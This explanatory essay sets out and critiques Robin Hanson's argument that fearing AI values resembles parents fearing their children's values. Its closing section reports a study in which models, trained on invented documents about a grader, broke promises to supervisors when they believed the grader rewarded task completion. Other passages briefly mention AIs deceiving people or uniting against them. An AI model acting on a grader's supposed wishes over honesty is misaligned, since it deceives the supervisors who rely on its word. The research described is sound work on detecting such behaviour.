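# Robin Hanson's argument that fearing AI values is like parents fearing their children's values

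## Who Robin Hanson is and what he argues

Robin Hanson is an American economist who argues that people have no special reason to fear artificial intelligences (AIs) for having values unlike their own. He compares this fear to parents fearing their children's values. Hanson sees AIs as another kind of descendant, and argues that human descendants would have come to hold strange values anyway. He adds that people have long lived alongside others whose values they dislike by sharing laws and trading with them. He is responding to the view that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a catastrophe, and that its makers must therefore get the values right before they build it.

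Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia. His official university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He worked on AI there from 1984 to 1993. In *When Will Computers Be Smarter Than Humans?*, Hanson writes that as a physics student in 1983 he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be close to out-thinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He says he was "quite wrong" and has kept that mistake in mind during every later burst of excitement about AI.

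Outside AI, he is known for early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events so that the prices serve as forecasts. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by "ems", emulations of human brains on artificial hardware. Much of his argument about AI values first appeared on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

### The view he opposes

The best-known advocate of the opposing view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. His side seeks a remedy in alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, want. In his 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson says that by "aligned" the pessimists mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". This is a hostile description, since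 one can ask that an AI not kill anybody without asking to control its every wish. Much of what Hanson says counts only against the second demand.

Value drift is change over time in what a person, a society or a line of descendants values, whether or not earlier generations would approve. The term also applies to machines. *Value Drift*, an entry on the AI risk discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a system that starts to interpret its goals differently as it learns.

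"Foom" is a scenario in which a single AI improves itself very fast and overpowers everyone else. Hanson criticized it in April 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose hosts had been badly shaken by an interview with Yudkowsky. He described the assumptions the scenario requires. Somebody assigns an AI system the task of improving itself. The system finds a method far better than anything the rest of the world has, one that works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude of improvement. The system's owners fail to notice. It changes from a tool that does particular jobs into an agent with plans for its own future, and its goals change radically. By then it is stronger than the rest of the world together, including other AIs. Hanson thinks several of these assumptions are unlikely, and that all of them being true is much more unlikely.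 A month earlier, he had put the chance that Yudkowsky is right at less than 1%, in an interview that the writer Richard Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023).

The Bankless hosts suggested that human intelligence is already a case of foom. Hanson had in effect answered this when he told Hanania that the largest innovations on record, those that brought about humans, farming and industry, each sped up growth across the whole world economy, never in one tiny part of it. The arrival of humans is an awkward example for him, since it did very little for the other apes.

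Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias but did not settle it. Yudkowsky once contributed to the blog, according to Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He argued that one AI could become far more capable than the rest of the world before anyone reacted, while Hanson expected many small advances from many competing sources.

### The argument in five steps

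Hanson's case about values is a separate matter from his doubts about foom. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Human values have always changed. Each generation tries to hand on its culture, and in time its descendants reject much of what it held most dear.
2. They will change faster in future, because Hanson expects technology and the economy to change faster and culture to keep pace.
3. AIs are descendants too. People make them and fill them with human culture, so they inherit from us by a route other than DNA.
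4. Different values alone are therefore no special reason to fear AIs, since human descendants would differ from us as well.
5. What keeps the peace between parties who want different things is law, together with the trade that law makes possible. It matters more that AIs should live under a law they share with us than that they should want what we want.

In step 4, Hanson argues that if the fear is sound, it applies to the future in general, so singling out AI is a mistake. He doesn't mean this as reassurance. When one of the Bankless hosts tried to sum up his view as saying that all life has something in common, Hanson corrected him. He said he had been trying to show how different descendants could become, and that anyone scared of foom should perhaps be scared of the ordinary future too. He also told Hanania, in describing what he called his "doom side," that a competitive world keeps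 selecting winners, and that the values that produce winners are probably not yours.

That comparison can fail if AIs' values would drift much further from ours than those of our human descendants would, or in worse directions. Someone who believes this can accept the first three steps of Hanson's argument without accepting the rest.

Hanson compares the two futures in a blog post from the spring of 2023, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*. Both contain powerful descendants whose values have moved away from ours. In the foom version, the descendants are made of "metal and math", the change comes much faster, and a lone AI is less likely to preserve "the property rights of obsolete humans". A reader commented that the list failed to highlight a difference that seemed important, that all humans die in one of the two futures. Hanson's phrase about property rights covers that outcome only by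 implication.

On Bankless, Hanson said the main problem with Yudkowsky's AI is that it is alone. An AI among millions of others has to keep the peace with them, but a single all-powerful AI could kill people without fearing anybody. Step 5 therefore depends on Hanson's position in the 2008 debate. If one system can overpower the rest of the world, no law will restrain it, and its values are the only protection people have.

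### How the argument developed

Hanson's argument about law came first. Hanania dates the post "Prefer Law To Values" to 10 October 2009, and "Seek Peace, Not Values" followed in 2010. Descendants were a prominent theme by 2016, when *The Age of Em* invited readers to think of ems as their own posterity. A review at Econlib that year objected that almost everyone takes "descendants" to mean biological humans, and that Hanson was smuggling a philosophical position into a work of social science. "On Value Drift" (2018) joined the two themes. In it, Hanson wrote that he could not see why people who worry about drifting values should focus on AI in particular.

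Most of the material dates from 2023, after ChatGPT had made human-like machines vivid to the public and an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* dates the Hanania interview to 14 March and the Bankless episode to 17 April. In May, Hanson spoke with a series of people who had thought hard about AI risk, including Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz, Scott Aaronson and Jaan Tallinn. Lantz listened to a series of these conversations and, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes them as an attempt to recast fears of AI doom as part of a wider fear of changing values and of the future.

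The two Quillette essays were both published in 2023. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, from April, argues that much of the alarm about AI is "othering", the habit of treating a group as alien and suspect because it is different. The August essay adds that natural selection does not favour creatures who fight their own descendants.

Hanson has since turned to what he calls cultural drift, changes in a society's norms that selection no longer corrects and that may make the society less likely to survive. In the post *Old Folks See Culture Change* he lists changes he has lived through, such as the decline of religion and patriotism and the growing attention parents are expected to give their children. He finds it shocking that nobody chose these changes in advance or checked them afterwards. In a later interview, The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing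 the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust.

This concern about drifting norms seems at odds with what Hanson argued in 2023, when he presented drift as the normal course of history and warned against trying to stop it. The two positions are compatible if he objects to drifting norms because they may leave a society unable to sustain itself, not because its ancestors would have disliked them. But he has plainly become more worried about where unguided change leads.

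### Whose comparison is it?

Hanson nearly always calls AIs "descendants". In the August Quillette essay, he calls them "literally our descendants", and he takes "mind children" in its title from the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. Others have called AIs children. The podcast Complete Tech Heads' *Future AIs will be our descendants, not our killers* misstates the title of his essay as "AIs Will Be Our Children", and Hanson lists an item by the same host, Tom Edwards, among his press appearances as "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". The phrase "deformed and misshapen descendants" is Hanania's, not Hanson's.

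Hanson comes closest to the comparison with parents on Bankless, where he said that each generation has "tried to train our children to share our culture", but the children have drifted away from it. David Hoffman, one of the hosts, objected that human change passes from parent to child in an unbroken chain, so each generation at least starts from the last, whereas an AI is a new form of life that starts with no inherited values. Hanson replied that nobody is drawing AIs at random from the space of possible minds, since language models are modelled on people and firms will build AIs to fill jobs and social roles that people held before. He conceded that this leaves open how much like us they will be, but asked, "how really close are your kids anyway?" When asked a little later whether he thought AIs would pick up human values simply because humans write them, he replied, "How is it that you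 think your children are like you?"

The comparison with parents is a fair summary of Hanson's argument, with two reservations. His examples mostly span centuries or longer, a far wider gap than the one between a parent and a teenager. The familiar image of a parent worrying about the young also suggests that the worry will prove groundless, which Hanson does not promise. He thinks our ancestors might well be appalled if they could see us.

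### How soon he expects powerful AI

Hanson has also long argued that AI able to do most of what humans do is far away. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, wrote that robots may need centuries to become better than people at almost all tasks. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that if progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how much research remains, there is good reason to think human-level AI is more than five years away. He has elsewhere suggested 2150 as a likely date for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He told Hanania in March 2023 that ChatGPT was "just not close" to a human mind, and that August he wrote in the Quillette essay that AIs were "at least decades" from being able to replace humans on most job tasks.

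AI progress by late 2026 has made these forecasts less plausible. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and it has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People still do most of the world's work, so "at least decades" has not yet been proven wrong. But Hanson's April 2023 description of AIs as "still quite weak" no longer fits, and 2150 looks very late.

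None of the five steps depends on a date, however. If AIs equal humans in 2030, values will drift sooner than Hanson expected, but AIs will owe just as much to human culture, and law will be just as useful for keeping the peace. Hanson pressed the Bankless hosts on this point, asking what they would say if changes they expected over a million years happened within a hundred.

Hanson's practical advice does depend on timing. He told Hanania that even if there is a serious problem with AI, the time to work on it is when something like the dangerous system actually exists. Until then, he said, people should save resources, watch, and be ready to act. Someone who thinks such systems now exist could accept everything Hanson says about values and still conclude, by his own reasoning, that it is time to work on the problem.

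## The claim that human values would drift anyway

Hanson made this forecast most compactly in his spring 2023 blog post on AI fear. Even without AI, he wrote, "our default future was never going to be aligned". He starts from three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
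3. Rates of technological and economic change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will soon hold values and beliefs very different from ours, and they will be unaligned whether or not anybody builds an AI. If this happens soon enough, some of us will live to meet them, and they will be more powerful than us.

Hanson had made much the same case a decade earlier, in a reply to the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that was later reposted online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. He emphasized lifespan more in that reply, arguing that if change speeds up while lifespans hold steady or rise, people see more change in their lifetimes, and the old have more reason to dislike the young who are displacing them. He quoted a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon warn of machines that outdo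 us at manufacturing, science and strategy, and he replaced their words for machines with "descendants". The warning still made sense, and he concluded that it was not specific to machines.

In the 2023 post, Hanson lists three differences between this ordinary future and foom, but he gives them little weight. He asks whether the material our descendants are made of can "really matter so much", finds the much faster change under foom implausible, and calls the safety of older people's property "far from assured" in the ordinary future too.

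Most people who responded to Hanson said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans, because they presumed that humans would still share much more of what we value. He complained that they could not explain why. He added that anyone who thinks this must also believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed much faster than it does now, and he asked readers how sure they were. One reader of the 2012 comment gave a good reason to be fairly sure. People have often held different values from their ancestors, but they have not typically had both the power and the wish to exterminate them. History is therefore better evidence that descendants' values will change than that descendants will kill their ancestors.

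### How much change fits into a lifetime

Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. At fifty times that rate, it would double about every three and a half months. This fits his forecast, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that after a transition lasting roughly a decade the economy may double "every few months or faster". In that forecast, however, he places the transition in the next few centuries, which is much vaguer than "the next century or so".

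If values change in strict proportion to the economy, and the economy changes 50 times faster than it does today, a 30-year generation would see as much change as 1,500 years at today's rate, about the time since the fall of the western Roman Empire. Hanson also imagines a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years at current rates, which would require a hundredfold speed-up.

But Hanson says only that culture "roughly" tracks the economy, and the result depends heavily on how closely it does. Suppose the rate of value change is proportional to the economy's growth rate raised to some power *a*, where *a* = 1 is strict proportion and *a* = 0 means the economy has no effect. A fiftyfold economic speed-up then multiplies the rate of value change by 50^*a*.

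| Power *a* | Speed-up in value change | Years of change, at today's rate, in a 30-year generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 210 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 |

Hanson's figures for the past suggest that *a* is well below 1. In a 2023 conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased, Hanson said that the economy doubled every thousand years or so until a few hundred years ago. Under strict proportion, every doubling brings the same amount of value change. The last thirty years, with two doublings, should have changed values as much as two thousand years of farming did, long enough to include the rise of both Christianity and Islam. Hardly anyone who lived through those thirty years would say they did. If they matched about three hundred farming years instead, *a* is near 0.55, and a generation in Hanson's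 fast future would see some 250 years of change at today's rate, as if an American of 1776 lived to see the present. That would be a serious shock, but a much smaller one than the 1,500 years of change under strict proportion.

The words "even without AI" are harder to defend. It is difficult to see how an economy could double every few months while its workers still took twenty years to grow up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he had trouble imagining a world where technology advances but never towards AI. If AI causes the speed-up, growth without it might be much closer to today's rate, and values would drift more slowly.

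Hanson can answer this objection in two ways. In "On Value Drift" (2018) he expected genetic engineering to change humans further, and he thought that ems, which run at machine speed, would inherit human plasticity and perhaps add to it. But ems may not reassure someone who already fears artificial minds. He can also argue that slow drift leads to the same values, only later. In the 2018 post he granted that faster change makes drift worse for people with "intermediate discount rates", who care about the future but care less the further off it is. Someone who cares only about next year loses little either way, and someone who cares equally about all future time faces the drift eventually. But many people probably care mostly about the next century or two, and they have reason to object if AI speeds up the drift.

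### Have values changed, or only habits?

In 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson whether human values had really changed that much. In Lantz's paraphrase, he answered that they had changed on nearly every topic people might have values about, including gender, family, work and religion. He told Mowshowitz that the ancients would fault us for abandoning their gods, talking back to authority, and putting romance above duty to the family.

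Grace replied that instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else, change a great deal, while a core of deeper values such as experiencing happiness has stayed much the same. She enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she would mind no longer wanting food she enjoys. *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Foresight Institute's notes of a talk by Hanson, makes a similar distinction. It says that laws and mission statements have plainly changed over the years, though one might say that human values have not, since people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter.

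Hanson replied to Grace that the ancients did not care much about happiness compared with us, which, if true, removes her best example. He also doubted that anyone can tell which of their own values are the core ones. People don't know whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit. Whether a value survives also depends on how abstractly one describes it. A person might accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if there is still music, or even losing music if people still enjoy something complex and skilful that resembles it. Hanson said it bothered him that he knew of no principle for choosing where to stop.

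Grace said that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value, even if you cannot say exactly what it is. She was sure it would be missing from a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger.

Hanson's doubt that anyone can tell core values from instrumental ones also weakens his own case. A long list of changed customs shows that behaviour and professed ideals have changed, which Grace had already conceded. If his doubt is justified, the list cannot also show that core values have changed.

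His account of the last few centuries also gives her some support. He told her that farming pushed people away from the values of foragers, and that we have partly gone back as wealth has relieved the pressure. We still obey hierarchies at work, as farmers did, but outside work we favour democracy, travel and art. In "On Value Drift" he had written that the trend in values looked "like a random walk", with no obvious limit to how far it could go. But values can vary in many ways, so if they drifted at random they should almost never return to where they started. If people went back to forager habits once they were rich enough, some underlying disposition probably stayed the same throughout.

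### What biology holds in place

Human nature is the most obvious thing that could limit this drift, and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel bases an objection on it. When another participant in an online discussion told him that Hanson had written a post agreeing with him, Garfinkel replied that he did not accept its main thesis. In his view, biology gives people "very strong biases toward certain values" and may even set firm limits, whereas an AI could lack those biases altogether. Anyone who worries about future agents with very different and bad values therefore has good reason to worry about AI first.

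Hanson conceded in 2018 that an AI not copied from a human brain could in principle have any values at all. But he expects, as he also told the Bankless hosts, that the jobs early AIs fill will keep them fairly like us in practice. When a reader suggested that human nature is less malleable than an AI's, he replied that he was questioning "the relative degree of value plasticity of humans vs AI".

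The same disagreement came up with Aaronson, who mentioned a novel in which Plato visits the modern world and quickly adopts its opinions about women and race. Aaronson thought the speed implausible but supposed that after a decade here Plato might find our world ordinary. Hanson observed that many people would say Plato could adapt only because he is human, and that minds from a wider range would not. He said that fearing AI in particular requires believing both that AIs' values would drift beyond certain bounds and that some core would keep our human descendants' values within them, whatever their technology and culture.

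Garfinkel gives a reason to believe both, at least for a while. Every past culture Hanson can cite consisted of people with much the same brains, bodies and childhoods, so the historical record shows how far values can move when those stay fixed, but not what happens when they change. Garfinkel's objection weakens as people begin to edit their genes or copy their brains, because the biases he relies on then become optional for humans too. It therefore applies better to the next few generations than to the distant future, which Hanson usually has in mind.

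Garfinkel also disagrees with Hanson about causes, and does not think that drifting values drove the great changes of the past. People didn't take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more accepting of slavery. To a large extent, the new technology and economy came first and the values followed. He guessed that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. This fits Hanson's second assumption fairly well, but it also suggests that values would not keep drifting without limit if technology stood still.

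### Competition instead of choice

Hanson could accept that technology drives changes in values, since he mainly denies that reason does. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, he called argument a relatively weak source of changing values. In his view, people's attitudes change as the world changes, and arguments seldom matter much. Mowshowitz objected that arguments matter to him, and he thought that most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse our rejection of slavery. Hanson attributes changing values to selection among cultures, in which those that persist, grow and attract imitators spread their values.

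*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi that Garfinkel supervised, works out what this would mean for the long run. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the hunter-gatherers around them, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi says no one chose farming, so it was not really a mistake, though the writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history.

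He finds three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a community can ignore its competitors. If only these could prevent it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of them appears. If each has a 40% chance of appearing, given that the earlier ones have not, the chance that none appears is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Dismissing an evolutionary future therefore requires being very confident that at least one of the three will appear.

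Assadi also gives some evidence on the other side. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at a cost to their economies. Hanson cites nuclear power too, as a case where the public saw a future vividly and voted no. So societies can refuse a profitable change for at least half a century. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary because it depends on two conditions that may end: people now live far above subsistence, so they can afford costly preferences, and technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate practices that do badly at any one stage.

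That last point is awkward for Hanson, who told Grace that his most confident prediction about our descendants was that they would be adapted to their circumstances. If selection already has trouble keeping up, a fiftyfold acceleration should make this worse, and values might change quickly without becoming better adapted. Hanson's later warnings about cultural drift suggest that he now shares some of this worry.

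Assadi also describes how AI might stop values from drifting. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI able to do nearly all human work need not die. People could copy it, protect it against errors, and restore an earlier version if its goals began to shift. A civilization that left its decisions and law enforcement to such systems might be able to keep its values indefinitely. Hanson wrote in the 2012 comment that stopping value change altogether does seem to require AI. If so, his list of differences between the two futures leaves out that people may be able to stop the drift only with AI.

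### Would the Greeks approve?

Even if Hanson has the facts right, it is not obvious why we should accept the drift. He often argues that our ancestors did not foresee how strange we would be or band together to prevent it, and that we would not be here if they had. Most people are glad that their ancestors did not prevent it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), argues that this gladness proves very little, because almost any being is glad that the process that created it didn't produce someone with different values. If we mistakenly set in motion a future full of creatures that want as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we left things alone.

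He says a better test is whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would. On this view, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why, so preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use that answer, because it attributes moral change mainly to reason. His argument requires that the Greeks would be appalled by us even after they understood everything. But if they would be, and we follow their example in leaving the future alone, we should expect to be appalled by our own descendants after full reflection. Carlsmith asks why that would be good. If uncontrolled drift leads to a future that is worthless from our point of view, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to exert more control over it, including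 control over humans as well as AIs.

Hanson claims that human values will drift so far that our descendants would be as alien to us as AIs. Greater drift would support this comparison, but it would also strengthen the case for trying to stop value drift in both humans and AIs. If he claims only milder drift, of a kind our ancestors could come to accept, the case for control weakens, but so does the comparison.

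Carlsmith does not think the drift will be that bad. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, and he wants any control to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. He also does not accept that influencing which people will exist amounts to brainwashing them. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person and you divert it to a button that will create another, you have not tampered with anybody's mind. He adds that training an AI is less like this than it may seem, because it changes a mind that already exists. He admits to feeling some of the discomfort that Hanson wants people to feel about controlling future values.

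Hanson's best answer predates the essay. In the 2012 comment, he called the attempt to prevent unwanted value change "value totalitarianism". He doubted that it was feasible, because either every team building AI would have to agree on the right values or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He was also wary of the concentration of power that either would require. Yet he did not rule the attempt out in principle, and admitted that it "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

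In 2023 Hanson argued that preventing change would do even more harm. A world that feared change enough to prevent it would have to govern itself as a single unit, which people have little experience of doing. It would probably never let colonists leave for other stars, because nobody could control what they became, so it would stay in one solar system and slowly decay. He told Grace that he would choose the expanding future over this one, even though its inhabitants would be very weird by our standards. He thought that delaying in order to learn more would make little difference, since people who had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any would not have learned much.

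Mowshowitz broadly agreed about the dangers of global governance but said he would accept them because he expected the alternative to destroy everything good. Hanson's main disagreement with him is over that expectation. Slow decay in one solar system would be worse than a strange but flourishing galaxy and better than a galaxy containing nothing of value, so Hanson's answer works only if the drifted future is worth something. He believes it will be. He expects a larger economy to hold more variety, and he expects some of our present choices to persist, much as cities stay where their founders put them. He considers an AI that turns everything into paperclips a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary process would favour.

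Carlsmith remarks that Hanson doesn't tend to say how alien would be too alien. When Mowshowitz pressed him on this, Hanson said he struggled to make such judgments. But he did say that vast uniformity stretching to the horizon would be, in Lantz's wording, "pretty disappointing", because the universe already looks like that.

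## The claim that AIs are our descendants

In his August 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants. This is separate from the claim that human descendants would come to hold strange values, and it depends on a broad definition of genes. He writes that your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes, in this sense, have been in culture. AI developers want their systems to share our world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value things such as friendship, music, markets, law and inquiry. AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass these on. Hanson concludes that AIs carry our genes forward and are therefore our descendants.

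Hanson concludes that hostility to AIs is misdirected. Evolution made people wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, but it also favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. He says it is a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight your descendants because they are strange.

Hanson compares AIs to people who leave Earth. Someone might want to forbid space travel because space is so much bigger than Earth that people living there would eventually dominate, and might even kill everyone back home. Hanson says that once both populations exist, it may make sense for each to promote its own side. But before anyone has left, there are no sides, and nobody has a general evolutionary reason to prefer one kind of descendant to the other. In this analogy, AIs are descendants who settle the space of possible minds. The argument against taking sides applies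 only until both sides exist, and AIs already exist.

Hanson allows one exception, that people who expect their own personal descendants to do badly in space have some reason to object to settling it. It matters far more for AI, because many families could have descendants in space, but almost nobody's family line continues through an AI. A reader made this objection on Overcoming Bias in reply to "Defy Your Neck Hairs", a post in which Hanson urges people to overrule their instinctive fear of powerful strangers. The reader asked whether most people would feel any differently if a single family, of another ethnicity and culture, were to become the ancestors of everyone on Earth.

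Another reader asked whether natural selection would favour animals that adopt infants at random from across their species. It would not if the habit were inherited through DNA, because the adopters would spend their resources on infants who mostly lack it. But if the adopted young learn the habit from those who raise them, it can spread. Hanson's argument therefore works for cultural inheritance but not for genetic inheritance, and reasoning from one can lead to the opposite recommendation about the same AI as reasoning from the other.

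### Which line of descent?

Tim Tyler's main objection in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) is that Hanson confuses different forms of inheritance. Tyler, who writes about memes (the units of culture that people copy from one another), argues that a person carries many independent lines of descent, each with its own generations. He says that even excreted gut bacteria count as descendants by Hanson's definition. AIs will probably inherit our memes, but they won't inherit our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. On this view, hostility to AIs is not a mistake, because it is one lineage resisting competition from another.

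Tyler believes that memes and DNA already compete, and he blames this competition for falling birth rates. People can't use the same resources both to learn and spread ideas and to raise babies. They once got many of their ideas from their families but now get most from outsiders, and an idea that spreads this way can do well even if the people who hold it have fewer children. If he is right, cultural descendants can flourish in ways that leave people with fewer biological ones, so anyone who advises people to favour "your descendants" needs to specify which kind.

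Hanson defends his usage in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, arguing that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of natural selection, of which evolution by DNA is a special case. The term covers any future thing that resembles an earlier thing and exists because of it. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, their movements are technically your descendants, though poor ones, since they share few features with you and soon stop. A computer virus is a better descendant, especially if it can alter its own copies. So is a novel that leads other authors to write similar novels.

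On such a broad definition, being a descendant cannot count for much by itself. Hanson accepts this and says which descendants most deserve indulgence: those that inherit the most features from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will probably do well by these standards. But an AI that killed everybody's grandchildren would clearly fail the standard about harm, and Hanson and the pessimists disagree about whether AIs might do that.

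One reader of the post pointed out that people seldom care about descendants just because they are descendants. They care about particular people, and about humanity because of traits that humans share. *Why I am not a successionist* supports this with an example in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. It argues that the chimpanzees would have lost something, however much the llamas had learned from them. The paper would accept very gradual change in humans, similar to our evolution from apes, if each generation endorsed the next and nobody was replaced at any particular moment.

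### Is the fear a prejudice?

Hanson also has an explanation of why so many people disagree with him, which came out of his conversations about AI risk in 2023. He arranged them partly because he had heard a rumour about a forecasting study in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, discussed four great risks. AI was reportedly the only risk on which discussion hadn't narrowed the gap between the two groups. The median expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

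In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson proposes that one factor best explains these differences: some people "other" the AIs more. They feel more partiality towards humans, in the way that others feel partial to their own race, gender or nation. He says that such people tend to share a whole set of views:

- Human values change slowly, and some human core keeps them within bounds.
- Early AIs will differ more from us, and then change further and faster.
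- AIs will be selfish, deceptive and good at uniting against us.
- Goodwill, more than law and competition, keeps the peace today.
- The experiences of AIs matter less than ours, if AIs have any.

In a note he added later the same day, Hanson says the correlation between these views is his evidence that partiality is driving them, and that the correlation would otherwise be puzzling.

A disagreement about facts could explain why people's views about AI are correlated. Suppose that each view depends partly on one shared factor and partly on unrelated influences, and that the factor's correlation with view *i* is *a*ᵢ. The correlation between views *i* and *j* is then *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ. If every view has a correlation of 0.7 with the factor, any two views have a correlation of 0.49. This holds whatever the factor is, so it could be partiality, or it could be a belief that training often produces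 capable agents with aims their makers never intended. Someone with that belief would expect AIs to have stranger values, to change less predictably and to deceive us more, even without feeling any loyalty to humans as a kind.

Hanson admits that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. To show that partiality comes first, he would need to look at views about which the two explanations make different predictions. Views on the moral worth of AIs are a good test, because thinking that a being is dangerous gives no reason to think that its suffering doesn't matter. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and are not bothered about minds being made of silicon. That counts against Hanson's explanation of the fears of the people whose arguments he most wants to answer.

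A YouGov survey that Hanson quotes in the post provides some weaker evidence. Of the 20,810 American adults surveyed, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Concern did not differ meaningfully by region, gender or political party. If a general hostility to outsiders explained the fear, one might expect the parties to differ, since they disagree sharply about immigration. AI experts were also more worried than superforecasters, which is awkward for Hanson because experts have had the most time to get used to AIs. But worried people may be more likely to enter the field, as the article he quotes points out.

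Carlsmith adds that some differences justify fear. If you dislike murder and Bob doesn't, you can reasonably worry about Bob gaining power. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, Hanson can attribute the fear of AIs to partiality only if AIs are in fact no more likely than future humans to kill people or create a worthless future. Othering might explain why people believe otherwise, but someone must first show that this belief is mistaken.

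The charge of othering is more persuasive against the idea that AIs will act as one group. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on this point, noting that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they have diverse interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Many takeover stories assume that AIs would unite. Another commenter replied that if none of the AIs is reliably aligned, the result might look much the same to humans whether or not they do.

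### What do AIs inherit?

Carlsmith questions Hanson's expectation that doing human jobs will keep early AIs fairly like us. He thinks Hanson infers the values AIs will have too quickly from how they are trained. An AI could do a human job well, and say the right things, without wanting what a human in that job would want.

Carlsmith has since given some reasons to expect AIs to be like us, in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*. He was working at Anthropic by December 2025, but spoke only for himself in the talk. He argued that natural selection could not make our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. But AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn to do particular tasks, so human ideas of good and bad are available to shape their preferences. He also observed that making AIs into reasonable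 assistants had not been very hard.

But an AI can know human values without acting on them, and Hanson's definition of genes concerns what produces behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what drives models' behaviour after reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model driven by its developers' intentions and one driven only by the score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

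Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AIs behaved, so the models had no conduct to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

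The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model could clearly be honest, since it kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would score well, but its honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. Over the training run, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers on harmless matters of coding style. There was little change when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and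 OpenAI's leadership.

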